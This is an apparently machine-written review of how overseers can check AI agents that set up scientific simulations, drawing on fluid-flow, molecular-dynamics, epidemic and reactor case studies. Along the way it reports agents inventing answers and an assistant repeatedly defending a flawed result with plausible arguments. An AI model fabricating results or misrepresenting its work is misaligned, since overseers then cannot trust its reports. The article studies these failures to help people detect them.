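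When nobody can read the equations from the file, the usual alternative is to compare the output with a known answer. *MOOSEnger* (2026) describes ten such tests in MOOSE. The tester first picks a solution, say u = sin(πx) sin(πy) on a unit square, and substitutes it into the diffusion equation −∇²u = f to get the source, f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). The agent receives the equation, the source and the boundary conditions, and its simulation should return the chosen solution. The tests measure how well an agent can turn a fully stated problem into an input file. They can't check the setup an overseer cares about, because nobody knows its solution in advance.

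### Fluid flow: runs that finish and runs that are right

Benchmarks for fluid flow compare an agent's results with those of an expert's simulation. An early one, *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), now serves mainly as a baseline. It set 24 programming tasks and 126 OpenFOAM tasks, of which the best models of the time solved 14 percent and 34 percent, respectively. A programming task counted as solved only if the code ran, its result was close to the reference, and the result got closer with a finer grid and shorter time steps. The threshold for "close" was lenient, allowing a squared error of up to 10 percent of the squared solution, or a typical deviation of about 32 percent.

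*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent systems on the OpenFOAM tasks, called FoamBench, and on its own set of 100 harder tasks, ExtFoamBench. The harder set covers ten situations, such as air flowing over a wing, a bubble rising through liquid and a stirred tank, with ten versions of each. To be accepted, a run had to finish, pass numerical tests such as stability and convergence, and match the reference on the quantities the task asked for.

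| System | FoamBench: finished | FoamBench: accepted | ExtFoamBench: finished | ExtFoamBench: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 of 126 | 6 | 8 of 100 | 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 of 126 | 5 | 27 of 100 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 44 of 126 | 21 | 13 of 100 | 0 |
| EasyFoam | 123 of 126 | 52 | 72 of 100 | 6 |

EasyFoam is the researchers' own system. All four systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might raise every figure. The results still show that choosing a system by the share of runs that finish can be misleading. Foam-Agent finished far more of the FoamBench tasks than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD got about four times as many accepted.

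Passing numerical tests is not enough to show that a simulation is correct. On the harder tasks, 62 of EasyFoam's runs passed them, but 56 of those failed the comparison with the reference. In 51 of the 56, the agent had extracted the requested quantities, but at least one physical result, such as the shape of a bubble or a flow rate, was outside the permitted range. Few of these were near misses, since doubling all the adjustable tolerances raised the number of accepted runs only from six to nine.

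Yin and colleagues also tested their references, using one task from each of the ten situations. Repeating the reference run, or solving it more precisely, always gave an accepted result. Changing one physical condition, such as by reversing gravity or halving the inflow, always led to a rejection. So the acceptance tests are stable and detect large physical errors. But a rejected run isn't necessarily wrong, because the agent may have made a different but defensible choice about something the request left open.

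One FoamBench run went wrong because of an inherited default, similar to the compressible fluids in Lie and colleagues' reservoir. The task asked for 500 iterations, but the solver stopped after 145 and exited normally. The agent had built the case from a tutorial whose files contained a rule that ends the run once the solution seems to have settled. A version of EasyFoam with its repair step disabled detected the conflict but didn't change the file. The full system removed the rule and reran the case, and the result passed.

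EasyFoam's planning step may help with such defaults before a run starts. It labels every entry in its specification as stated in the request, derived from the request, filled in by default, or unresolved. It blocks the run if an unresolved entry affects the physics. But it would not label a rule that the agent copied from a tutorial without noticing.

### Molecular simulations: better models, quieter failures

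*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark for molecular dynamics. It has 200 problems for two standard simulators, GROMACS and LAMMPS, and asks for quantities such as the density of a liquid or the stiffness of a metal. Each answer must fall within 5 percent of an expert's value, or within the statistical uncertainty if that is larger. The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenHands, solved 69 percent of the easy problems and 30 percent of both the medium and the hard ones.

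Claude Opus 4.8 completed the final simulation stage in 87 percent of its GROMACS runs, and GPT 5.5 did so in 91 percent. But Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 17 to 20 percent of the hard GROMACS problems, depending on the software around it, so finishing the simulation was not the main obstacle.

Ambiguous questions are an unlikely explanation. Four doctoral students and one master's student, all working in molecular simulation, each worked through ten of the problems with the same starting files. All 95 quantities they reported fell within the tolerance.

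As models improve, a larger share of their failures produce no error message. For the weakest model tested, Qwen 3.8 27B, the simulation had run without errors in only 1 percent of failed attempts, compared with 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38 percent for GPT 5.5. Stronger models get past the errors that account for most of the weaker models' failures. Their overall results are still better, but the absence of an error message becomes a weaker sign of success.

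Kumar and colleagues located the mistake in these quiet failures by running the expert's analysis script on the agent's own output. If the script gave the right answer, the agent had misread a sound simulation; otherwise, the simulation itself was wrong. The simulation was wrong in 31 percent of all failed attempts by GPT 5.5 and 18 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.8. The analysis was wrong in 7 and 3 percent, respectively, and the agent invented an answer in 6 and 1 percent.

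Analysis is harder than it appears from these shares. When the researchers gave two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correct output for 50 problems and asked only for the final quantities, each got 72 percent right.

The main results come from one run per problem. In a smaller test, GPT 5.5 attempted 50 problems three times each. Its total score hardly changed between runs, but it got the same verdict all three times on only 40 problems. A single run therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the model's overall performance than of whether it can solve a particular problem.

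The same models correctly answered 80 to 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about these simulations, including questions on which command or method suits a given problem. An agent can therefore explain the right method and still write an input file that does something else, so asking it about its approach is a poor substitute for checking the file.

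## Checking parameters in a biological model: an epidemic example

The equations of a basic epidemic model fit on a few lines, and an agent can usually load them from a software library. The parameter values are riskier. The user supplies some, the agent derives others, and the agent picks a value itself where the request is vague.

Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026), in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, describe a case with all three. They asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to compare ways of vaccinating Italy against a new respiratory virus. According to the prompt, infected people become infectious after a latent period of about 3 days and stay infectious for about 5. About 0.8 percent of them go to hospital, for 10 days on average. The vaccine is 85 percent effective, and Italy can spare 55,000 hospital beds.

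The prompt also gave the basic reproduction number, R0, as about 2.5. R0 is the number of people an average case infects when nobody is immune.

The agent had to compare four strategies: no vaccination, a slow rollout, a rapid rollout, and a moderate rollout combined with a few months of reduced contact in schools and workplaces. Figures for the vaccination rates and contact reductions were deliberately left out of the prompt.

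### From R0 to a transmission rate

The agent chose a model that sorts people into compartments. People start as susceptible, become exposed when they catch the virus, then infectious, and finally recovered. Two other compartments hold vaccinated people and hospital patients. Vaccinated people can still catch the virus, but at 15 percent of the usual rate.

The agent's input file needs a transmission rate, β, instead of R0. Susceptible people in age group i catch the virus at the rate

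β × Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (Iⱼ / Nⱼ)

where Cᵢⱼ is the average number of daily contacts that a person in group i has with people in group j, and Iⱼ/Nⱼ is the share of group j that is infectious. The table of all the Cᵢⱼ is the contact matrix.

R0 depends on the matrix only through its largest eigenvalue, or *spectral radius*, ρ. If everyone had the same number of contacts, ρ would equal that number. Otherwise, ρ gives more weight to the groups with the most contacts. Suppose a population is half children and half adults. Each child meets 10 children and 3 adults a day, and each adult meets 3 children and 6 adults. The average person has 11 contacts a day, but ρ is 11.6.

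For Italy, the agent calculated a ρ of about 13.9. The recovery rate is one divided by the infectious period, or 0.2 per day. The formula, which also appears in the documentation of Epydemix, the library the agent was using, is

β = R0 × recovery rate ÷ ρ = 2.5 × 0.2 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 0.036

A reader can check this by multiplying 13.9 contacts a day by 5 days and by a β of 0.036, which gives 2.5 infections. The agent reported β as 0.0359742, although Gozzi and colleagues note that the assumptions don't support so many digits.

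The agent's prompt included instructions to derive the transmission rate from the contact structure and not to use a preset value, so the study doesn't establish whether the agent would have avoided the preset without that warning. Epydemix's default transmission rate is 0.3 and its default recovery rate is 0.1, according to its function reference. These values give an R0 of 3 if everyone has one contact a day, but about 42 with Italy's contact matrix.

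### Two mistakes in numbers

The mistakes in this table are constructed examples, and the agent made none of them. The last column comes from the early growth of the epidemic. With a latent period of 3 days and an infectious period of 5 days, infections grow at a rate r per day, where (1 + 3r)(1 + 5r) = R0, and double every 0.69/r days.

| Setup | β | Infectious period | Actual R0 | Infections double every |
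|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.036 | 5 days | 2.5 | 4.7 days |
| Contact matrix left out | 0.5 | 5 days | 35 | 13 hours |
| Latent period counted as infectious | 0.036 | 8 days | 4.0 | 3.6 days |
| Same mistake, with β recalculated | 0.0225 | 8 days | 2.5 | 6.3 days |

Leaving out the contact matrix gives β = 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The simulated virus then has an R0 of about 35, more than twice the 15 that Gozzi and colleagues use for measles, so almost anyone who looked at the curve would notice the error.

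The 8-day mistake is harder to see. A person carries the virus for 3 + 5 = 8 days, so an agent might enter 8 days as the infectious period, which makes the recovery rate 0.125. If β stays at 0.036, R0 rises to 4. That value is plausible for many respiratory viruses, and the epidemic curve has its usual shape. β could easily stay unchanged when one scenario file inherits it from another and changes only the recovery rate.

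An overseer can catch both mistakes by calculating R0 from the values in the input file and comparing it with the specification. This check doesn't catch the version in the last row, where the agent made the same mistake before deriving β, so R0 is correct but the epidemic grows too slowly. The doubling time reveals this error, so it is worth checking as well as R0.

The *attack rate*, the share of people who ever catch the virus, gives a rougher check. In a population that mixes evenly, the attack rate z satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), so it is 89 percent for an R0 of 2.5 and 98 percent for an R0 of 4. The agent's simulation without vaccination produced 80.4 percent, which is reasonable because attack rates are usually lower when some age groups have few contacts.

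The agent had planned a check of this kind, but it wrote down the wrong formula. It expected 85 to 90 percent, which is about right, but it based that range on 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 2.5, that formula gives 60 percent, the share of people who must be immune before the epidemic starts to shrink. An overseer who sees a list of planned checks should still work through at least one of them.

### What a parameter registry can catch

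The agent used tools that Gozzi and colleagues added to Epydemix, which divide the work into four steps. In the *discover* step, the agent lists the available models and their parameters. In the *declare* step, it writes a short configuration file, which the software validates before anything runs. The *run* step carries out the simulation. In the *inspect* step, the agent requests summaries such as the size and date of the peak, so it doesn't have to write its own code to read the raw output.

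Validation relies on a *parameter registry*, a list that software can read. It records each parameter's purpose, units, permitted range, default value, dependencies on other parameters and type, such as rate, probability or duration. The registry can stop an agent from entering a negative rate or a probability of 5.

Such a check rejects only impossible values, and a wrong value often falls within the possible range. A recovery rate of 0.125 per day could be wrong for the disease being modelled but reasonable for another. If the agent typed 0.08 instead of 0.008 for the share of people who go to hospital, the value would still be a valid probability, but simulated patients would fill ten times as many beds.

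Similarly named parameters can also have different meanings in two interfaces to the same library. To cut school contacts by 70 percent, the agent wrote a "reduction" of 0.7. In Epydemix's web interface, "reduction_factor" is the share of contacts that remain, so 0.7 would cut them by only 30 percent. A range check would not catch a mix-up, because both parameters take values between 0 and 1.

The web interface also accepts either R0 or a transmission rate. If a request contains both, the interface drops R0 without a warning, as Epydemix's documentation explains. A request for Italy with an R0 of 2.5, a 5-day infectious period and a leftover transmission rate of 0.3 would run with an R0 of about 21, although the request would still show 2.5. The interface returns the parameter values it used only if the user asks for them.

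Checks on the structure of the model don't help with this kind of error. In *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws up a diagram of the compartments and the flows between them. The system rejects diagrams with invalid flows before it writes any code, and later checks that no compartment becomes negative and that the total population stays constant, apart from deaths. All four setups in the table above would pass these checks. The system also fits its parameters to observed cases, which could reveal an R0 of 4 where the true value is 2.5, but a hypothetical new virus has no observed cases.

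A value can be valid and in the right units but still come from the wrong population. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording what was measured, along with its unit, time, population and uncertainty. In the Italian study, the agent applied a hospital share of 0.8 percent to every age group, as the prompt implied, but the default values in Epydemix's web interface rise from 0.2 percent in the youngest group to 18 percent in the oldest. A model with a single value for all ages isn't useful for deciding whether to vaccinate old people first.

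### Counting hospital beds on paper

An overseer can test the hospital figures without running anything. Each patient occupies a bed for 10 days on average, so the epidemic without vaccination should use

59.4 million people × 0.804 infected × 0.008 hospitalized × 10 days ≈ 3.8 million bed-days

This should equal the area under the reported curve of occupied beds. The agent reported a peak of 94,781 beds and 33 days above 55,000. A bell curve with that peak and width has an area of about 3.76 million bed-days. The real curve won't be exactly bell-shaped, so the agreement is partly luck, but the figures are clearly consistent with each other.

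The calculation also shows that the simulator treated the agent's hospitalization figure of 0.008 as a share, as the agent intended. The agent entered it for a parameter named "hospitalization_rate", which Epydemix's function reference describes as the rate of hospitalization from the infectious compartment. If the simulator had treated it as a daily rate, alongside a recovery rate of 0.2 per day, about 3.8 percent of infected people would have gone to hospital and the epidemic would have used about 18 million bed-days, which the reported curve rules out.

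The bed-day calculation takes the attack rate from the agent's own report, so it can't detect an error in R0. An epidemic with an R0 of 4 would have a higher attack rate and a larger curve, and the calculation would still match the curve.

An overseer with access to the agent's files wouldn't need the bell curve. Each run saves an *output bundle*, a folder with the daily number of people in each compartment, the daily flows between compartments, and a copy of the configuration. Adding up the hospital column gives the exact number of bed-days.

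The flows also matter for the attack rate. The library's built-in attack rate calculation is wrong when vaccinated people can still catch the virus, and the agent's instructions included a warning about this. In all four runs with the framework, the agent instead added up the flows of susceptible and vaccinated people into the exposed compartment. This avoided the kind of mistake seen in EpidemIQs, where agents sometimes counted vaccinated people as past infections.

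### What the 50 sessions measured

Gozzi and colleagues also compared agents that had the framework with agents that had only the ordinary library and its documentation. They ran each of five tasks five times under each condition, for 50 sessions in total. The table gives the median cost per session.

| Task | Library only | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compare three intervention scenarios | $0.79 | $0.72 |
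| Fit a model to data | $0.89 | $0.64 |
| Fit a model, then project forward | $1.31 | $0.67 |
| Find the best date for a school closure | $1.01 | $1.82 |
| Vary measles vaccination coverage | $1.56 | $1.37 |

The differences in the first and last rows are small enough to be due to chance. The framework made the two fitting tasks clearly cheaper, probably because the agents had less to figure out about using the library.

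The framework added 81 cents, or 81 percent, to the cost of the school-closure task, which tested 18 possible start dates. That is worth paying for a decision that matters. With the framework, the agent ran each date separately and saved its configuration and random seed in its own bundle, so anyone can repeat a single date exactly. Without the framework, the agent ran all the dates in one loop. It organized its results differently in each of the five sessions and kept the full data for every date in only three.

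The comparison measured cost, time and how much both varied between runs, but not whether the answers were correct. Gozzi and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that would measure correctness. The framework also did not make the results more consistent. In four runs of the vaccination study under each condition, the peak number of beds under rapid rollout ranged from 1,090 to 45,161 with the framework and from 11,187 to 34,872 without it.

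### Does rollout speed dominate?

The wide range comes mostly from the vaccination rates, which the agent had to choose. In the run that Gozzi and colleagues publish in full, it chose these:

| Strategy | Share of susceptible people vaccinated per day | Peak beds | Days above 55,000 beds | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 0 | 94,781 | 33 | 80.4% |
| Slow rollout | 0.001 | 81,309 | 29 | 72.7% |
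| Rapid rollout | 0.01 | 3,183 | 0 | 5.6% |
| Combined | 0.005, plus 8 weeks with 70% fewer school and 30% fewer work contacts | 15,299 | 0 | 26.3% |

The agent concluded that "rollout speed dominates" and that rapid vaccination alone beats the combined strategy on every metric. It called contact reductions a substitute for speed and "not a superior complement to it". It listed the rates and said the conclusion held for these assumptions, so this isn't result laundering. But a reader who saw only the headline would take the conclusion for a general finding about vaccination.

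The conclusion that faster vaccination lowers the peak is safe, and a slow rollout overwhelmed the hospitals in all eight runs, whichever low rate the agent chose. The ranking of the rapid and combined strategies is unreliable because they differ in both the vaccination rate and the contact reductions. The agent never simulated 0.005 a day without the reductions, or 0.01 a day with them, so it had no basis for saying how much the reductions add.

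One of the missing cases appears in another run, where the agent took "rapid" to mean 0.005 a day and the peak was 45,161 beds. The combined strategy in the published run added contact reductions to the same vaccination rate, and its peak was 15,299 beds. The comparison is rough because the runs may differ in other settings, such as the start date, but it suggests that the reductions cut the peak by about two thirds.

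The ranking also reversed in that run, with the combined strategy peaking lower than "rapid" rollout, which reached 45,161 beds. Over the four runs with the framework, the combined strategy's peak averaged 19,944 beds with a standard deviation of 7,428, so it cannot have exceeded about 31,000 in any of them. The attack rates imply the same reversal. Whether rapid vaccination beats the combined strategy therefore depends on the number the agent picks for "rapid".

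A short calculation shows why the vaccination rate matters so much. Vaccinating a share v of the population with an 85 percent effective vaccine reduces R0 to 2.5 × (1 − 0.85v), which falls to 1 when v is 71 percent. Reaching that share takes about 122 days at a rate of 0.01 a day and 245 days at 0.005. Without vaccination, hospital occupancy peaks after 100 days. The rapid rollout therefore gets close to the threshold in time to flatten the wave, and its own small peak came on day 128, close to the calculated 122 days.

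This depends on vaccination starting on the first day of the simulation, when only about 200 people in Italy have the virus. The rapid rollout would also have to reach about 594,000 people that day. If it started 60 days later, only a third of the population would have the vaccine by day 100, and the rapid strategy would probably do much worse.

An overseer could test the conclusion by asking for simulations at six vaccination rates from 0.001 to 0.013 a day, each with and without the contact reductions, and with vaccination starting on day 0, 30 or 60. That makes 36 runs, and each needs only a few changed lines in the configuration. The most useful result would be the lowest rate at which vaccination alone keeps occupancy below 55,000 beds. The existing runs show that this rate is between 0.001 and 0.005 a day if vaccination starts on day 0. Health officials could then compare it with the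 rate at which they can actually vaccinate people.

### When the data can't settle a parameter

Agents also estimate parameters by fitting a model to data, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that each estimate is right. In *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026), a team of agents fitted a standard five-parameter model of how a drug's concentration in the body changes over time. The parameters include the rate at which the body absorbs the drug (Ka) and the volume of the central compartment (Vc), which is roughly the blood and the organs the drug reaches quickly.

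The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the true values. The agents wrote a new script for each of 100 concentration profiles. Every script ran without crashing and passed an automatic check of code quality. For 78 profiles, all five estimates were within 5 percent of the true values. The other 22 profiles had slow absorption, and the data were not enough to determine Ka and Vc separately. The agents still estimated their product accurately.

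For example, suppose the true values are a Ka of 0.2 per hour and a Vc of 50 litres. An estimate of 0.25 per hour and 40 litres gives the same product and might fit the data almost as well. A doctor who wants to reach a target concentration quickly calculates the first dose by multiplying that concentration by the volume, so the wrong estimate would make the dose 20 percent too small. These numbers are invented, but a real error that hardly affects the fitted curve can affect a decision in the same way.

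With real patients, nobody knows the true values. An overseer can instead ask the agent to repeat the fit from several starting values. If the fits are equally good but the estimates of Vc differ, the data haven't determined Vc, and the agent should report a range or only the product. The same test helps with an epidemic model fitted to case counts, because a higher transmission rate with a shorter infectious period can produce nearly the same early growth.

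## Testing the finished run for numerical and physical errors

An agent can enter the right equations and parameters and still report a wrong number, because a simulator solves its equations only approximately. Tests on the finished run show how close the approximation is, and some also expose wrong physics. A sensible order starts with tests that need only the run's own output, moves on to those that need extra runs, and leaves comparisons with measurements until last, because measurements cost the most and often don't exist.

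### Residuals and balances

A simulator turns its equations into a large set of algebraic equations, at least one per mesh cell, and repeatedly improves an approximate solution. The *residual* measures how far the current values are from satisfying these algebraic equations. The solver stops when the residual drops below a set tolerance, and if that never happens, there is no solution to interpret. Warnings along the way matter less. For example, MOOSE may try a time step that is too long, fail, and repeat it with a shorter one, so *AutoMOOSE* checks the log to see whether a run reached its final time instead of rejecting every run with a warning.

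A solution can have a small residual and still have a large error. The relative error can be as large as the relative residual multiplied by the *condition number*, which measures how strongly a problem amplifies small disturbances. With a residual of 10⁻⁸ and a condition number of 100, the solution is accurate to within one part in a million. With the same residual and a condition number of 10¹², the error could be larger than the solution itself. A small residual also doesn't show that the simulation solved the right equation.

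The next test is the balance of whatever the system conserves, such as mass or energy. The amount that entered, minus what left, must equal the change in the amount inside. A failed balance often indicates an inconsistent calculation. One version of Chiang and He's graphene reactor model was off by 4.4 percent because it calculated the gas flow at cell centres in one place and at cell faces in another. A balance can't detect a wrong reaction rate, or a wrong inflow like the one in the GEOS input files. Passing is also weak evidence when the simulator can't finish a run without conserving mass, as with JutulDarcy.

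The same output can show whether the run broke a physical limit, for example by producing a negative concentration. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* describes X-ray scanning code that assumed the wrong range of scanning angles. The resulting image had 5,326 negative values, which are physically impossible because no material absorbs a negative amount of X-rays.

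### Cases with known answers

A *limiting case* is a version of the problem simple enough to solve by hand. Turning off the chemistry in the graphene reactor, for example, should leave the same share of methane everywhere, because nothing consumes it. This test can expose a faulty flow calculation, but not an error in the chemistry.

Some checks against known answers are too loose to catch an error. In Chiang and He's reactor, an inlet speed of 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45 passed a test of the flow's shape, which required the gas at the centre of the tube to move twice as fast as at the inlet. The test missed the error because that ratio is the same at any speed where the flow stays smooth. The ratio of two is also for a round pipe, but the published models describe a flat channel, where the ratio is 1.5.

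Calculating the speed from the gas supply would have exposed the error at once. At the reactor's pressure and inlet temperature, the supply is about 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. The tube's cross-section is 5.07 square centimetres, so the gas enters at 345 centimetres per second.

A tester can also check the program itself with *manufactured solutions*, which are known answers picked in advance, as in MOOSEnger's tests. They repeat the run on finer meshes and check that the error shrinks at the rate the numerical method should achieve. This matters most when an agent has written its own solver or added a component. One of the graphene assistants added a component because MOOSE had no suitable term for the build-up of a substance in a gas of varying density.

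A manufactured solution checks only the terms it exercises. The graphene models at first used a transport term that is wrong when the gas density varies but equivalent to the correct one when the density is constant. A manufactured solution with constant density would not have revealed the error.

### Refining the mesh and the time step

Suppose a slab generates heat evenly throughout its thickness, and a coolant keeps both faces at the coolant's temperature. An agent simulates the slab with 5, 10 and 20 cells and finds that it is on average 10.80, 10.20 and 10.05 degrees warmer than the coolant.

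With a well-behaved method, the error shrinks in proportion to hᵖ, where h is the width of a cell and p is the *order* of the method. Each new mesh halves h, so three results are enough to estimate p:

p = ln[(10.80 − 10.20) / (10.20 − 10.05)] / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2

Halving the cells therefore divides the error by four. *Richardson extrapolation* uses this to estimate the result for infinitely small cells:

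10.05 + (10.05 − 10.20) / (2² − 1) = 10.00

The *grid convergence index* turns the difference between the two finest meshes into an error band, with a safety factor of 1.25 when there are three meshes:

1.25 × (|10.05 − 10.20| / 10.05) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.6%

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, gives these formulas. The engineer Patrick Roache proposed the index in *Perspective* so that researchers would report refinement studies uniformly.

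Real problems rarely produce such neat numbers. In the tutorial's own example, the pressure in a supersonic air inlet converges at order 1.79 rather than the theoretical 2, probably because of shock waves, uneven cells and similar complications. A much larger gap suggests that the meshes are too coarse or that something is wrong. Phillips and Roy (2014) warn that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough. Even when they aren't, refining a mesh can reveal that it is inadequate, such as the one in MooseBench whose cells were wider than the reacting layer.

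An agent may skip all this and report that a finer mesh changed the answer by only 0.5 percent. That figure means little without the ratio of the cell sizes. If the coarse cells are 1.1 times as wide as the fine ones and the method is second-order, the estimated error is 0.5 / (1.1² − 1), or about 2.4 percent. The tutorial recommends a safety factor of 3 when there are only two meshes, which makes the index about 7 percent. The time step needs the same kind of test, because refining the mesh doesn't remove the error from steps that are too long.

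Now suppose the request said that the slab's back face was insulated, and the agent cooled it by mistake.

| | Both faces cooled (the agent's setup) | Back face insulated (the request) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 10.80 | 40.80 |
| 10 cells | 10.20 | 40.20 |
| 20 cells | 10.05 | 40.05 |
| Observed order | 2 | 2 |
| Extrapolated value | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| Grid convergence index | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The agent's answer is a quarter of the correct value, even though its mesh refinement study has no flaws. The grid convergence index measures only how far a result is from the value the simulation approaches as the mesh gets finer. The NPARC Alliance tutorial cautions that this value may not be the true one.

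The agent's run also passes an energy balance check, because all the heat leaves the slab in both setups. To find the error, the overseer has to check where the heat leaves. None should cross an insulated face, but in the agent's run half of it does.

A hand calculation also exposes the mistake. If q is the heat generated per unit volume, L the thickness and k the conductivity, the average temperature rise is qL²/(12k) with both faces cooled and qL²/(3k) with one cooled and the other insulated. Here qL²/k is 120 degrees, so the averages are 10 and 40 degrees.

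### A plausible explanation for wrong equations

Chiang and He call a run that converges and looks plausible but contains wrong physics a *false summit*. *Silent drift* is their term for an unchecked value carrying over from one stage of the work to the next, as the inlet speed did. Their novice built the graphene reactor in six stages, with GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and with Claude Opus 4.6. The novice worked with each assistant twice, once with instructions drawn from the research literature and once without.

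One simulation looked finished but was wrong because of an error in the transport term. The gas expands about fourfold as it heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so the correct equation uses the product ρuY, where ρ is density, u is velocity and Y is methane's share of the mass. Without the literature instructions, both assistants chose a MOOSE component that uses uY, which leaves out density. Wherever the gas expands, this version removes methane as if a reaction were consuming it, at a rate equal to Y times the expansion rate, which is about 100 per second.

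Diffusion evened out most of the effect, so methane's share dipped only from 0.002500 to 0.002483. But the dip was centred on the copper, exactly where growing graphene would use up methane. In another version, which effectively left out transport by the flow, the share fell to about 27 percent of its inlet value. A run with the reactions turned off shows that chemistry caused neither drop, though both plots looked as if it had. After the correction, the inlet and outlet values in a run without reactions differed by less than 0.01 percent.

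The other false success appeared after the transport was right, in the model that Claude built with the literature instructions. Claude left out the term that slows growth as the surface fills, inverted the formula for gas density, fixed the methane concentration at its inlet value, and entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams. In one revision, the surface was 98.5 percent full after half a second. The run still converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was accurate almost to the computer's rounding error.

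The assistant's argument rested on the Damköhler number, the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed. When the number is low, methane arrives faster than the surface uses it, so the composition of the gas hardly changes. The argument was persuasive because this is a reasonable description of such a reactor, but it explains only the steady methane level, not the speed of growth. When the user questioned the result again, the assistant gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and then a different argument with the same conclusion.

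A full layer of graphene contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre. The paper's parameters imply that about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles arrive per square metre each second, so a full layer needs around 90 seconds to form. Another rate in the paper implies about 1,700 seconds, so the reference value is uncertain, but half a second is far too short in either case.

The methane level is a second clue. Filling the surface in half a second would take about an eighth of the methane that enters the simulated tube in that time, and that drop should have been visible in the gas. A balance of the gas alone can miss this, so an overseer should also check that the carbon leaving the gas equals the carbon the surface gains.

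A manual audit eventually found the errors by comparing the formulas term by term with published ones. Chiang and He now recommend calculating the filling time in advance and auditing any run that is more than ten times faster than that. The literature instructions cut the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, but they did not prevent the false summit. The counts of each kind of failure are less certain, because the user classified the failures without an independent reviewer.

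### A stage that tries to reject the run

*AutoMOOSE* automates this kind of challenge with a Skeptic stage, which applies fixed tests to every completed run and accepts only runs that pass them all. A simulation of grain growth must start with the requested number of grains and reach its final time, and the number of grains must never rise. Theory also predicts that one divided by the number of grains increases linearly over time, so the Skeptic stage fits a line to that quantity and rejects the run if R² is below 0.90.

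The tests are stricter when the simulated material conserves a quantity. For an iron-chromium alloy that separates into two phases, the total amount of chromium may drift by at most one part in 100,000, the energy must fall, and the compositions must approach their known equilibrium values. The paper's one alloy simulation passed, with a drift of 0.63 parts in 100,000.

Of 25 grain-growth tasks, 19 ran to completion and 15 passed the Skeptic's tests. The same 15 met the benchmark's own scoring criteria, which the paper presents as independent corroboration. However, this agreement adds little evidence because the two sets of tests overlap heavily. The benchmark's criteria also require a completed run, a falling number of grains, a positive growth rate and an R² of at least 0.90.

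The R² test can also reject sound runs. For comparison, the researchers used simulations that people had set up at three temperatures where grains grow. Two of the three have R² values of 0.750 and 0.804 and would fail. In the coolest of them, only two of 15 grains disappear, and the plot has a few steps instead of a line.

A straight line can also have the wrong slope. Four of the benchmark runs used placeholder values for copper's properties, which made the boundaries between grains far too mobile. According to the paper's results table, three of the four met every criterion except completion, so the scoring would have accepted them had they finished. Elsewhere the paper describes these runs as failing on the first step, which doesn't fit the table.

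The paper's main quantitative check concerns activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up grain growth. The agents entered 0.230 electronvolts, ran 1,000 simulations and recovered 0.228 from the growth rates. This is good evidence that the system handles temperatures, units and analysis consistently, but not evidence about copper, because the simulations should return whatever value someone enters. An earlier set of runs with 15 grains gave 0.296, 29 percent too high, even though the fit had an R² of 0.994.

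### How the Judge Agent study decided what was wrong

The Judge Agent applies standard tests in many fields. Before a run, it checks the units, the boundary and initial conditions, the type of problem, how much computing the run needs, and whether the problem has a single stable solution that the method will converge to. If a check fails, the setup goes back for redesign, up to three times. After the run, an audit covers residuals, conservation, symmetry and physical limits.

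The checks before the run cut silent failures from 56 of the 134 cases (42 percent) to eight, and the audit cut them to two (1.5 percent). Of the 134 cases, 72 were tasks from outside scientists. The system solved 64 of these (89 percent) with the Judge and 38 (53 percent) without it. The audit flagged six of the 64 solved tasks. Of the eight tasks not solved with the Judge, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer. Three of the rejections were correct because the problems had no well-defined solution.

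A result counted as wrong if it differed from a baseline by more than the tolerance for its field. For the 72 tasks, the baseline came from the scientist who had submitted the problem and had already solved it with specialist software. The same scientist judged the new result. An independent coordinator collected all the tasks before any were run, which guards against picking easy ones afterwards. But many of the baselines were probably simulations too, so if the system and the scientist made the same unrealistic assumption, the result would count as correct.

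The 72 tasks in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* are better evidence than the full 134, because 12 of the other cases were used to design the Judge's checks and 50 were deliberately awkward. For the same reason, neither 42 nor 1.5 percent is a rate to expect in ordinary work. The supplement also lists three failures that the audit missed rather than two, which would raise the final rate from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. The main text and the supplement name different language models as the one used to produce the results. The paper discloses that its only author founded the company that develops the system. Three outside researchers repeated the 12 design cases, but the paper reports no outside repetition of the 72 tasks.

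Most of the tests above would also miss one of the two failures that the paper acknowledges, which involved buckling. The equations for a perfectly straight column under a heavy load have a solution in which the column stays straight. This solution has a tiny residual, conserves energy and persists under refinement, but a real column bends at the slightest disturbance. Adding a small sideways push to the simulation would reveal the problem. The paper proposes such perturbation tests but does not implement them.

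### When the calculation is right and the model is not

The tests described so far compare a simulation with equations, physical laws or other calculations. Validation needs measurements, preferably ones that nobody used to set the parameters. The Judge study compared simulated ignition times for a mixture of methane and air with laboratory measurements. Over 15 combinations of temperature and pressure, the simulated times differed from the measured ones by 6.3 percent on average, compared with 3.8 percent for an expert's simulations.

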